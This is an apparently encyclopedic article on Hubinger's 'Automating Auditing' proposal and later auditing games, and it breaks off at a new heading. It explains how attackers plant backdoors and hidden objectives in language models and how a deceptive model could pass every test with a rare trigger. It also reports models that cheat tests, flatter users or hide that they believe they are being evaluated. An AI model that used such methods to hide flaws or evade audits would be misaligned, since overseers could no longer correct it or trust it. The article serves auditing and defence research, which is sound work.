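# Hubinger's "Automating Auditing" proposal: AI auditors that find deliberately inserted model flaws

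## The auditing game: roles, rules and scoring

*Automating Auditing* is a research proposal that Evan Hubinger published in August 2021, when he worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. It belongs to interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. In the proposal, people first play a game in which an attacker plants a flaw in a language model, an auditor who sees only the altered model describes the flaw, and a judge scores the description. Researchers then train a language model to do the auditor's job and describe in plain language what is wrong with a given model.

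Hubinger wrote the proposal for Redwood Research, a new organisation in Berkeley, California, that works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend. Redwood was already working on a different project, which its chief technology officer, Buck Shlegeris, described in *Redwood Research’s current project* (2021). The team had begun at the start of August to build a fiction-writing model that would never continue a story with someone getting injured. MIRI (2021) opened its October newsletter with that project and mentioned Hubinger's proposal in a single line. Hubinger had also invited anyone who liked the idea to try the whole proposal or just the auditing game.

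A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed while people use the model. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes for each input. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a much smaller set of texts, which changes its weights and therefore its behaviour. Anyone with a copy of the model can read all of these numbers, but there may be billions of them, and they are unlabelled.

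### The original game at OpenAI

Chris Olah's Clarity team at OpenAI was already using an auditing game to measure its progress two years before Hubinger's proposal. Hubinger, posting as evhub (2019), described the game at the time in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. One researcher alters a neural network, for instance so that it classifies images containing both dogs and cats as rifles. A second researcher receives only the altered network and has to work out exactly what the first one did, using only interpretability tools and without looking at cases where the network goes wrong. The idea was that interpretability should catch problems reliably, without having to "get lucky". Olah commented under the post that it gave a "pretty accurate description" of his views. The post gives no figures on how often the auditors won, which Daniel Filan wanted to know in a later review.

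Hubinger moved the game from image classifiers to language models. He expected language models to be closer to general AI than anything else researchers could then work with, and his second step needs an auditor that can write. He also added a written specification and a judge, because free text calls for both. A classifier that labels a dog and a cat as a rifle is plainly wrong, but an odd sentence about tax policy may or may not be wrong, so someone has to state beforehand what counts as correct.

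### The rules

The judge first writes a specification of how the model should behave and gives it to the other two players. Hubinger expected to use the same specification for all experiments, perhaps one as basic as continuing text the way an average person on the internet would. A stricter specification might also forbid a particular kind of bad output, such as statements with a certain bias.

The attacker then produces the target model, the altered model that the auditor will examine. The attacker may use any method, such as training a new model, fine-tuning an existing one or editing weights by hand, though Hubinger thought that training from scratch would usually be too difficult.

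Researchers have since found ways to edit networks with billions of weights by hand. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme called TrojAI, describes the best-known technique. It treats certain middle layers of a language model as a store of keys and values, where the first part of the layer turns a subject into a key and the second part retrieves the matching fact. The editor computes the key for the chosen subject, searches for a value that makes the model produce the desired words, and solves an equation for new weights that change only that pairing. One team used this approach to plant hidden behaviours with 15 clean examples and their 15 altered counterparts, and the behaviours often appeared on cue nearly 100% of the time.

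The attacker should aim for the worst violation of the specification that the auditor will still miss. A larger flaw is usually harder to hide because it gives the auditor more to find.

The auditor receives the target model with all its internals, and so can use both black-box tools, which work only with the model's inputs and outputs, and white-box tools, which also read or change its internal numbers. The auditor does not get the training data, the original model if there was one, or any information about how the attacker made the target model. The auditor must describe in writing how the target model departs from the specification. The attacker and the judge, by contrast, know exactly what the attack was, what the auditor has done, and what the auditor plans to do next.

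Finally, the judge compares the auditor's description with the modification and gives a score based on whether the auditor caught all of it or only part. Hubinger gives no numerical scale. He mentions that the judge could also score the attacker by the size of the attack, but this mattered little to him because he wanted to automate only the auditor.

### What the auditor may run and compare

Hubinger found it hard to decide how freely the auditor may run the target model. He most wanted to imitate situations where nobody can simply produce an input on which the model misbehaves, because he expected interpretability to matter most there. Forbidding test runs would build that situation into the rules, but Hubinger preferred to start without a ban. If interpretability tools still help auditors who can test as much as they like, that shows the tools are useful instead of assuming it in the rules.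 Unlimited testing also forces the attacker to invent flaws that testing does not reveal, and Hubinger thought such attacks would be more realistic and valuable in themselves. He also worried that auditors under artificial restrictions would spend their effort on strange ways around them.

TrojAI later went through something like this. Its test team planted trigger phrases in language models, such as "mercury laboratory thermometer", and taught each model a fixed response to its phrase. Fine-tuning made the trigger words so likely that a model given only "mercury" would complete the phrase by itself. Reese and colleagues recount that this made the flaw very easy to detect, so the team had to find something subtler. The new trigger led the model to answer the user's question correctly and then drift into an advertisement for a fictional product, in wording it had not seen in training.

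It might still turn out that attackers cannot hide anything from an auditor with unlimited tests. For that case Hubinger lists restrictions to add by degrees:

- The auditor may use only prompts and fine-tuning data that already exist somewhere on the internet, which leaves the attacker free to corrupt behaviour in situations that no existing text covers.
- The auditor may use text from one part of the internet only, say the discussion site Reddit, while the attack affects only the model's behaviour on other text.
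- The auditor may have only limited computing power, enough to run the model on a small selection of texts but not on a huge collection.
- The auditor may not test the model on data at all and must rely entirely on interpretability tools.

Limits on data can interfere with many interpretability tools, which need to run the model on artificial inputs. Feature visualisation, for example, searches for an input that activates a chosen neuron as strongly as possible, and the result rarely looks like anything a person would write or photograph. Hubinger therefore suggests allowing any artificial input and restricting only natural text.

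The rules also limit how auditors can compare the target model with other models. Olah's team was also working on model diffing, which *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes as a systematic way to find what differs between two models in terms of high-level concepts. If the attacker fine-tuned an existing model, an auditor who had the original could subtract its weights from the target's and study only the difference. Hubinger forbids this but lets auditors train their own baseline model. If the rules limit the auditor's data, the baseline must be trained on the same limited data, and a further restriction could require it to be smaller than the target.

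TrojAI's experience suggests that the ban on access to the original model matters a lot. Reese and colleagues report that detection became significantly easier when many models descended from one known source, because a detector could look for anything odd in how a model differed from that source. For this reason, the programme trained its models from scratch where it could, although it could not afford to for large language models. The ban makes the game harder than some real cases. For example, TrojAI also considered an adversary who downloads a public model, plants a hidden behaviour and uploads the result under a similar name. A suspicious user could then fetch the original and compare the two. Hubinger's rule better fits a developer checking its own new model, with no version known to be sound.

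### Three sample games

Hubinger illustrates the scoring with three imagined rounds. In the first, the attacker fine-tunes a model on media from one side of the political spectrum. The auditor samples some text, tries simple prompts, notices that the model brings up politics more than it should, and reports that someone has made it more political. The judge gives a medium-low score because the report is true but misses the slant.

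In another round, the attacker fine-tunes a model on false statements about countries' capitals. The auditor inspects the key-value stores described above, finds that the entries for capitals are consistently wrong, and reports this. The report covers the whole modification, so the auditor earns a high score.

In the remaining example, the attacker tries to remove every mention of transformer-based language models from a model's training data. The transformer is the network design behind nearly all current language models. The auditor runs the model on the whole of Wikipedia and finds suspiciously low accuracy on the page about machine learning. A rule that limited natural text to Reddit would have prevented this test. The model's stored knowledge turns out to include machine learning in general but not the transformer. Yet the model correctly answers the auditor's question about BERT, a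 well-known transformer model. The auditor reports that the model does not know what a transformer is. This differs from what the attacker set out to do, but the auditor receives a high score because the judge establishes that the attacker cleaned the data poorly and that the auditor described the result accurately.

So the judge has to score a description against the actual model, not against the attacker's account of the attack, which may be wrong. This is demanding, because the judge needs an independent way to find out what the modification did. The example is also odd because an average person on the internet could not say what a transformer is either, so it is doubtful that this model has a flaw under the simplest specification.

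### The false-positive objection

A commenter on the post raised the problem that an auditor could find a real violation that the attacker had nothing to do with. Suppose the specification asks for text that an average human would write, and the attacker does something clever involving transformers. The auditor might instead find that the model fails to capture the fact that a paperclip is bigger than a staple, and report that as a violation. Any model will contain millions of such violations.

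Hubinger agreed that he should have said more about this and offered three remedies, ideally used together. First, the attacker should plant a larger violation than any the model already contains. If auditors keep reporting accidental flaws, the attacker can infer that bolder attacks would also escape notice. Second, the judge can write a tighter specification, for instance by naming a baseline model as the standard of normal behaviour. The auditor could sample text from this baseline but not look inside it, since otherwise a single altered neuron would be trivial to spot. Third, auditors should keep improving until they can pick out behaviour in the target model that a language model wouldn't normally learn from general web text. If every attack consists of fine-tuning on some dataset, for example, there is a correct answer about what kind of dataset it was.

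Demanding more of the auditor works only when someone knows the right answer. In the game, the attacker and the judge both know it, because the attacker planted the flaw and the judge watched. If nobody has tampered with the model, there is no known answer to check the auditor against, and a strange finding could be the most important flaw or one of many trivial ones.

This objection has mattered in practice. Reese and colleagues call false positives a major issue throughout TrojAI, since detectors kept mistaking ordinary errors for planted behaviour. The test team made the models as accurate and robust as was reasonable so that the planted flaws would stand out, much as Hubinger had advised attackers to do, but the competing teams still had to build filters for false alarms. The programme also found that models pick up exploitable shortcuts from their training data with no attacker involved,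 such as always associating cows with grass. These shortcuts make it harder to distinguish a flawed model from a sabotaged one, as an auditor in Hubinger's game must do.

### Trojan detection and anomaly detection

Another commenter asked whether the auditing game was essentially trojan detection, the problem TrojAI worked on. A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger in the input sets off. Someone replied that trojan detection is one version of the game, but a big difference is that Hubinger's attacker knows the auditor's methods when designing the attack. This makes the auditor's task much harder. The difference is one of degree, because TrojAI's test team sometimes studied existing detectors to make a round difficult. In a round on Android malware, the best detector they tried scored 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against one type of attack, where 0.5 is equivalent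 to guessing.

TrojAI also differs from Hubinger's game in the answer it scores. A TrojAI detector returns only the probability that a model contains a trojan. The programme at first scored this by cross-entropy, which for a clean model and a stated probability *p* gives a penalty of −ln(1 − *p*). The penalty is about 2.3 for an answer of 0.9 and infinite for an answer of 1, so teams spent much of their time calibrating probabilities. TrojAI later switched to ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random trojaned model above a random clean one. Neither measure tests whether a detector can identify what the trojan does, whereas the auditor's whole answer in Hubinger's game is a description of the flaw. About half of TrojAI's 19,264 models were clean, but Hubinger's auditor always faces an altered model, so the game as he wrote it never tests whether an auditor can recognise that nothing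 is wrong.

Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Redwood later tried in small-scale experiments, is less like the auditing game. The defender has a model and a set of trusted inputs, and must decide whether the model processes each new input by the same internal mechanism as the trusted ones. The defender flags individual inputs and doesn't have to describe any flaw, and no judge supplies a specification. The commenter who drew this comparison also stated the attacker's goal in the auditing game more precisely than Hubinger had, saying that the flaw should be so subtle that the auditor couldn't produce an input that triggers it even with a description of the flaw.

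Attacks of that quality would take time to develop. Hubinger wanted the first rounds to give people practice in all three roles and to show which attacks the existing tools caught, so that researchers could improve those tools before facing harder attacks. A later reviewer of the post says Hubinger explained that he meant it as a framework for a research team to use over years, rather than a short contest like those at hacker conferences. The reviewer came to agree, expecting that in a short contest the auditors would fail and the attackers would have little reason to try anything new.

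## Why Hubinger wanted it: the argument and its premises

Hubinger wanted the game mainly because he worried about deceptive models. A deceptive model in his sense behaves well while people train or check it because this serves some other goal. Such a model must be able to lie, and it must also understand something about its training process and how to manipulate it, as Hubinger explained in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022), a later post that ranks interpretability problems by difficulty. He did not expect every reader to worry about deceptive models, so he added several reasons that do not depend on them.

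### The argument in six premises

1. Training may produce deceptive models.
2. Once a deceptive model exists, people will struggle to detect it, because it can fool their checks too.
3. Good behaviour on every input that people can check does not show that a model is safe.
4. Training must therefore select for models that run the right algorithm internally, and not only for models with the right outputs.
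5. If developers train a model to score well on a measure of transparency, it will learn to satisfy the measure without being transparent, unless the measure is very robust.
6. A measure that robust requires models that oversee other models.

Hubinger did not defend premise 1 in the proposal but referred readers to earlier writing on deceptive models. He gave fuller support for premise 2 in 2022, arguing that a deceptive model could adopt a simple policy without knowing how its weights encode its thoughts. For example, it could rarely think about deception, or behave well until something very strange happens. He compared this to people beating a lie detector, and guessed that people could learn to beat any detector current neuroscience could build. He admitted that the comparison is loose, since researchers have better access to a model's neurons than to a person's, but a model may also have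 more control over its own thinking than a person does.

Premise 3 rests on an example from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that its makers did not reveal. A deceptive model could follow the rule "behave well unless the input contains the two factors of RSA-2048". To apply the rule, the model only has to multiply two numbers and compare the result with RSA-2048, which it has memorised. To trigger the bad behaviour, a tester would first have to factor RSA-2048, which no publicly known method can do in a feasible time. The model therefore passes every test, and training never penalises the bad behaviour. If someone with a far better computer factors the number years later and the factors appear in the model's input, the model can infer that it is no longer in a test staged by its developers and stop behaving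 well.

The example works for any condition *C* that is easier to recognise than to produce. The model computes a good answer *g(x)* when *C(x)* is false and a harmful answer *b(x)* when *C(x)* is true. The testers can only write inputs for which *C(x)* is false, so the model looks identical to a harmless one that always computes *g(x)*, however many tests they run. An auditor who can read the model's internals might find the multiplication and the comparison, and could then describe the flaw without being able to trigger it.

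This shows that testing alone cannot guarantee safety, but whether ordinary training tends to produce models with such rules is a separate question, covered by premise 1.

Premise 4 follows if the earlier premises hold. A deceptive model can choose its outputs to score well on whatever developers reward, so improving the reward or the dataset does not remove the deception. Developers would have to examine how the model arrives at its outputs and know what to look for. Hubinger suggested, for the sake of argument, a myopic model, which cares only about its next output and so has no reason to deceive anyone for later gain. He later noted that a myopic model might still cooperate with future versions of itself and end up acting much like a model that plans far ahead.

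Premise 5 is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people optimise for it. In an example from *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, developers add a penalty to training whenever interpretability tools indicate that a model cares about gold coins. Training can lower the penalty by removing the model's interest in coins, or by changing the model so that the tools no longer detect that interest. Hubinger judged in 2022 that progress on tools that withstand such training was "essentially nonexistent". He proposed starting small, with a numerical measure that researchers associate with copying heads, the parts of a transformer that copy earlier words. Researchers could train a small model until all its heads score as copying heads, and then check whether the model has found ways to do other things regardless.

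Premise 6 is the most speculative. Hubinger hoped to solve the gaming problem with recursive oversight. A strengthened version of the model, such as many copies working together, would inspect the model during training and supply the training signal. In one variant, relaxed adversarial training, the overseer only has to describe a kind of situation in which the model would misbehave, not produce an actual input. That would avoid the RSA-2048 problem if the overseer understood the model well enough. Hubinger said he was optimistic about this, but he had no working example.

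He did not expect an automated auditor to serve directly as such an overseer. He designed the game so that researchers would run into the same difficulties early and learn three skills:

- They would learn to find failures by working out what algorithm a model runs, in cases where they cannot produce an input that makes it fail.
- They would learn to check a model for any violation of a general specification, whereas most interpretability work explains one narrow behaviour at a time.
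- They would learn how to make one model's internals understandable to another model.

### Reasons that do not depend on deception

Someone who rejects premise 1 may still want better interpretability tools. Researchers who explore a model freely tend to explain the parts that are easiest to explain, which Hubinger calls best-case transparency. He thought the game would push them toward the tools they lacked for worst-case transparency, which means understanding a model well enough that no important flaw escapes notice.

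*A transparency and interpretability tech tree* states the difference in terms of logic. Let *P(c)* mean that component *c* of a model has some property. A best-case result establishes *P(c)* for a component that the researcher picked, such as one attention head. A worst-case result establishes a claim about the entire model, such as "for every *c*, not *P(c)*". Explaining 99% of the components does not establish this, because the property may be in the remaining 1% or arise only from the way several well-understood components interact. Safety claims usually have the worst-case form, since people want to know that no part of a model is dangerous. So do claims that a fact is not stored in a model, since an auditor has to rule out every place where it could be.

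The game makes auditors work on claims of this kind because the attacker will put the flaw where the auditor is least likely to look.

Hubinger also pointed out that nobody has to train on the auditor's verdict. Olah preferred to use interpretability as an independent check on a finished model, and a better auditor improves that check. This mostly removes the need for premise 5, but only if developers keep the check out of training. If they keep changing the training process and retraining until the auditor finds nothing, they may end up with a model whose flaws the auditor cannot detect.

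Researchers can also use the game to compare auditing methods fairly, since its rules allow any approach. Hubinger contrasted interpretability, which he likened to neuroscience, with an approach closer to cognitive science, in which researchers form a theory of what a model is doing and test it with behavioural experiments. He doubted that behavioural tests would be enough, because of cases like RSA-2048, but he wanted to use the game to find out. Researchers have since run that comparison, and the results might have surprised him.

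Later work has strengthened the case for testing interpretability tools on problems with a known answer. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, review evidence that several popular methods produce plausible explanations even for untrained networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-imaging study that found apparent signs of social emotion in a dead fish. Researchers can't tell from a convincing explanation alone whether a tool has found something real. In the auditing game, the judge can check the explanation against the flaw the attacker inserted.

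### Do planted flaws prepare anyone for natural ones?

The weak point of the argument is the inference from success in the auditing game to success on real models. Natural flaws aren't deliberately inserted, and inserting a flaw can leave traces of its own, such as the overly likely trigger phrases in TrojAI's models. Learning to look for these traces will help an auditor win the game but won't help it find flaws in models that no one has tampered with.

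Some evidence suggests that at least one tool carries over from planted flaws to problems nobody planted. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to translate another model's activations into English and a second to reconstruct the activations from the English. Hubinger, by then at the AI company Anthropic, was a co-author. On a benchmark with a deliberately misaligned model, AI agents did better with these translations than without them. Anthropic also used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed that it was being evaluated but did not say so. Nobody had planted that belief, and the researchers confirmed these findings by other methods.

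This is encouraging, but it is only one kind of finding from one tool. Researchers can count the planted flaws that an auditor misses on the benchmark. They can also confirm what the tool found in Claude Opus 4.6, but they can't count what it missed because they have no list of the model's natural flaws. A high score in the game therefore does not establish a detection rate for natural flaws.

Deceptive models raise a harder problem, because premise 2 seems to weaken the case for the game. If people cannot detect a deceptive model after training, it is odd to have them practise on trained models. But Hubinger wanted them to use the skills during training, to stop deception from arising. *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* makes this clearer than the proposal did. It recommends auditing games for the fourth of its eight levels, where tools can establish worst-case claims about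 models that are not deceptive. Detecting deception comes at level seven. Hubinger considered it more dangerous to work against a deceptive model than against the training process, which exploits a measure only through small, simple steps that researchers might learn to follow.

At level four alone, however, researchers' tools would work only on models that are not deceptive, and researchers could not tell which models those are. Hubinger proposes checking for a precursor, something a model must have before it can become deceptive, such as the ability to plan far ahead. If training reliably keeps the precursor out, nobody has to detect a deceptive model. This works only if the precursor is necessary, because the check would miss a model that became deceptive without it.

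Winning the auditing game shows that an auditor can find what an attacker hid in advance. It is much weaker evidence that the auditor could catch a model that actively adapts its own thinking to avoid discovery, unless the attacker built such a model for the game.

### Can anyone understand a whole model?

The strongest theoretical result against worst-case transparency appeared a year after the proposal. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can backdoor a classifier in a way that no efficient method can detect. They gave two kinds of construction, which differ in what the auditor is allowed to see.

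One works for any classifier, though it protects the attacker only against auditors who can run the model but cannot look inside it. It uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can create. The altered classifier behaves normally unless the input carries a valid signature, and then it gives the answer the attacker wants. This turns the RSA-2048 example into a theorem that a tester without the key cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original.

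The other construction also defeats auditors who have the complete weights and even the training data, which Hubinger's auditor does not get. It covers much simpler models, such as random Fourier features, where the training algorithm draws a large set of random wave-like functions and learns only how much weight to give each. The attacker runs this algorithm as written on the correct data but replaces the random draws with numbers that contain a secret pattern. To distinguish these numbers from truly random ones, an auditor would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result for networks with a single hidden layer of random units.

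Language models have many layers, and training adjusts all of them, so the white-box theorem does not apply to them. The researcher Lawrence Chan connected the theorem to the auditing game in 2024, in *What progress have we made on automated auditing?*, and remarked that a task can be impossible in theory but feasible in practice. The theorem is also a bigger problem for the game than for Hubinger's purpose, because the game's attacker may be a skilled cryptographer, whereas *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* only requires tools to work on models that normal training would produce.

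Goldwasser and colleagues concluded that defenders should look for ways to neutralise backdoors without detecting them. Brief further training does not reliably help, because the signature-based backdoors can survive it. Adding random noise to inputs helps only if the defender knows roughly how much the attacker alters them. The defender could also verify the training, including the source of its random numbers. This is close to Hubinger's preference for controlling how a model is produced over inspecting the result.

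Two leading research teams have meanwhile put less weight on understanding whole models. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand a model's mechanisms fully, by breaking models down into understandable components and describing how these work together. In December 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year, toward research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The reasons were largely practical, such as a growing need to investigate why models had misbehaved. A year earlier, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering. These changes in priorities are only weak evidence that a full understanding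 of models is out of reach.

Another reason Lindsey gave supports premise 3. Newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, so the team worries that outputs and written reasoning will reveal less about them. On this view, researchers need to look inside models more than before.

Some researchers have become more hopeful about the larger aim. Cammarata's working hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) is that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, and that people can now understand most neurons even in very large models. Shone and Dunlap (2026) provide some support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Others are unconvinced. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research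 Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' internals, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*.

Even if Cammarata is right, readable neurons would be best-case transparency on a very large scale. That would greatly help an auditor, and Hubinger thought researchers might reach worst-case transparency by explaining more and more pieces. But if only "most neurons" are readable, an attacker could still hide a flaw in the rest.

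### What a failure would show

Hubinger argued that the project would be worthwhile even if it basically failed, because researchers would then have a concrete style of attack that no auditor they were able to build could find. He thought this would give others a definite problem to work on and would be a counterexample to the idea that people can make current systems safely auditable.

A commenter called Ofer asked what such a failure would look like, since the researchers could always say that their models were too weak and that ten times the computing power or a better architecture might work. Hubinger replied that they would presumably also say which attacks were too hard for current models, and that this would be valuable to know.

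The reply supports only the weaker half of the claim, namely that a list of attacks beating every available auditor is useful regardless of why the auditors fail. Such a list is not an impossibility result, because it covers only the auditors that somebody has tried. To prove an actual impossibility result, Goldwasser and colleagues had to specify a class of models, state their assumptions and rule out every efficient auditor at once.

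Ofer's objection was especially strong in 2021, when informed readers already expected automation to fail. The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research in the field, praised the game as a way to build benchmarks, since anyone can define a particular attacker and measure auditors against it. It called automated auditing against a human attacker a good long-term goal, but one that seemed "quite intractable given current capabilities". A failure teaches little when everyone predicts it and would explain it the same way. Researchers can learn more by keeping the attacks and testing stronger auditors on them later. If an attack keeps succeeding as the auditors improve, weak models become a less convincing explanation.

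## What happened when people and AI agents played

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, including Hubinger, had four teams of people play an auditing game on a language model. They then gave the same task to AI agents, which can repeat the game any number of times. Other groups have since built larger versions of the game.

### How much came from the proposal

The clearest trace of the 2021 post before then is a question Lawrence Chan asked on the AI Alignment Forum in July 2024, titled *What progress have we made on automated auditing?* Chan linked to Hubinger's post, restated the game between attacker and auditor, and asked how far anyone had got with it in practice. The question appears to have drawn no answers. Chan's own examples were discouraging, such as a 2023 trojan detection contest in which entrants who tried to recover the planted triggers did little better than chance.

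That summer Hubinger supervised a student project on automated auditing. It compared small language models before and after fine-tuning, and found that internal features related to the fine-tuning topic changed more than other features. This method needs the original model, which the auditor doesn't get under Hubinger's rules.

Hubinger's later involvement is well documented, since he co-authored both Anthropic's 2025 game and the report on its auditing agents, but the influence of his 2021 post is harder to establish. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), the largest set of auditing games so far, cites the 2025 game but not the post. Three of its authors had written the agents report with Hubinger. The paper uses the term "auditing game", but Olah's team was using it before Hubinger's proposal, so the term does not show that the idea came from the post.

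### Four human teams

The target model in the 2025 game had a hidden objective of getting high scores from reward models. A reward model scores a language model's answers during training and can have biases that people don't share. The target had learned of 52 such biases, all invented for the experiment, and acted on most of them. For example, it put chocolate into recipes and would not reveal why. The auditors had to find the one objective that explained dozens of odd behaviors.

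Three of the four teams found the inserted flaw. This shows that people can win a fairly hard version of the game, but one model and four teams are too few to estimate how often they would win. More rounds would have been hard to run. Sam Marks, the lead author, estimated that building the target model took eight to twelve months of one person's work. Also, a team that has learned the answer cannot play again.

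Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the target from a public model, Llama 3.3 70B, so that others could study it. Two simple black-box methods that had exposed the original model's objective in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples almost never worked on the copy. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many separate features, was more promising. With it, the team found one feature that became active when the model showed quite different biases, such as recommending films or writing needless decimal places. They did not run a game with the copy, so they could not tell whether an auditor who saw this feature would have guessed the model's objective.

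### Replacing the people with agents

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Marks, trentbrick and colleagues, July 2025) described three agents that do parts of an auditor's work. Human auditors differ in skill and experts are scarce, but researchers can start many copies of an agent from the same state, give half of them a new tool, and see whether that half wins more often.

The first agent, the investigator, played the same game as the human teams. It could talk to the target model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. Anthropic published an outline of one run. The agent started with ordinary conversation, catalogued the model's odd behaviours until about turn 100 and searched the training data soon afterwards. It checked alternative explanations between turns 443 and 530, and from turn 658 to turn 780 it tested the model on every major field of knowledge.

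Under realistic conditions the investigator won 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses, so the researchers added an outer agent that pooled the findings of many runs, and this raised the win rate to 42%. Boyer (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a set of reading-group notes named after the report, puts the number of pooled reports at ten. If each run wins independently with probability 0.13, the chance that at least one of *n* runs wins is

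1 − 0.87^*n*,

which is about 75% for *n* = 10. The pooled result of 42% is roughly what four independent runs would give.

The calculation assumes that the ten reports were as good as the average single run. If so, the outer agent often had a correct report but did not choose it. That is understandable, since on average only one or two of the ten would have been correct and nothing marked which ones.

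The other two agents had easier tasks. One receives a description of a behaviour and builds a test for it, and 88% of its runs produced a test that could distinguish a model with the behaviour from one without it. An auditor in Hubinger's game, however, has to come up with the description. The last agent holds hundreds of probing conversations, looking for anything alarming, and it brought out seven of ten implanted behaviours. A person still has to read the many transcripts it flags. In these tests the researchers had put the behaviours into the models' written instructions instead of their weights, and Boyer notes that the agent sometimes used those instructions to uncover them.

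Marks and colleagues acknowledged that they had developed the investigator on the same game they used to test it, so its win rate may overstate its ability. They also noted that implanted behaviours may differ from those of real models. And the agents sometimes failed where a person wouldn't, for instance by losing track of a long investigation, so a tool that helps an agent may do little for a human auditor.

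The investigator also had access to the training data, which Hubinger's auditor does not get, and relied on it. The agents won mainly when they had either a search tool for the data or a sparse autoencoder. But according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the autoencoder helped only when the researchers had trained it on the same data as the target model, including the documents that described the biases. They worried that it was working as a complicated search engine for that data.

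### AuditBench

Testing on one target model can't show which auditing tools work in general. AuditBench has 56 target models covering 14 behaviours. These include flattering users, quietly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy, and giving only positive feedback to people who say they are Anthropic researchers. Each behaviour appears in four models. Two learned it from example conversations and two from invented documents that describe it. Within each pair, one model is more resistant to confessing than the other.

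The auditor is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can always chat with the target, and in most conditions it also gets one extra tool. After a fixed amount of work it submits ten guesses, and a language model judge counts a win if any guess describes the implanted behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each of 13 tool configurations, for a total of more than 11,000 audits.

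AuditBench's scoring is more generous than Hubinger's. His judge scores one description by how completely it captures the flaw, whereas an AuditBench agent can make ten guesses and get nine wrong without penalty. A developer who received those ten guesses about a new model would still have to find out which, if any, was true.

Even so, the agent won only 35.5% of the time by chat alone. The table shows how some of the extra tools changed that win rate, using the revised paper's figures.

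| Extra tool | Audits won |
|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Having the target write the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the target's answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated testing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the target toward honesty | 22.3% |

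The three best tools are all black-box. In each, a second language model writes many varied prompts, runs them on the target and returns the results. Without the second model, the tools did not help the agent.

White-box tools did worse. Sheshadri and colleagues tried five, including sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering (adding a chosen pattern to the model's activations), and activation oracles (models that answer questions in words about another model's activations). On the easiest group of targets, the five tools raised the win rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On the models most resistant to confessing, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. The hardest group combined that resistance with learning from example conversations, and no tool of any kind improved on plain chat there by more than 2.1 points.

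A few tools did much better on particular models than they did on average. One model is sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turns to specific laws. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone, and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed active features for AI governance and regulation. With two of the black-box tools with helpers, it succeeded in 15. No white-box tool helped with the model that favours Anthropic researchers. When the agent had that model write the user's side of a conversation, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent then knew what to test.

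### Evidence that the agent did not use

Some tools produced good evidence but did not help the agent win, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. They measured it by running each tool without the agent and asking a judge whether the output contained enough evidence to identify the behaviour.

In two thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion, the agent never used it. Other tools distracted the agent. Agents that read Petri's reports questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas taken from the reports. Honesty steering was worse, because the steered models often generated confessions to faults they did not have.

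The agent also sometimes had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One target cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns only the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Another target gets peppier as a conversation goes on. Petri's reports described this directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

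The white-box results measure a tool together with a particular agent, and a stronger agent might make better use of the same output. The tools can also improve. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) replaced AuditBench's honesty steering with a new version and tested it on the models that had learned from documents. The agent's success rose to between 83% and 91%, compared with 42–44% without steering and 35–39% with the original tool. That is about as good as the best black-box tool on those models. AuditBench therefore doesn't establish that access to a model's internals is of little use. But steering changes the internals to get a more candid answer, and the auditor can use it without understanding how the model works.

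Another source of doubt is whether the target models show the behaviours they were trained to have. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models built on a smaller base model, Qwen3-14B. Only 7 showed their documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the unaltered base model did. This does not overturn AuditBench's main results, which come from the larger Llama models, because those models passed the original team's own checks. But when an auditor fails to find a documented behaviour in one of the smaller models, the model may not show that behaviour.

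### Reading a motive from the activations

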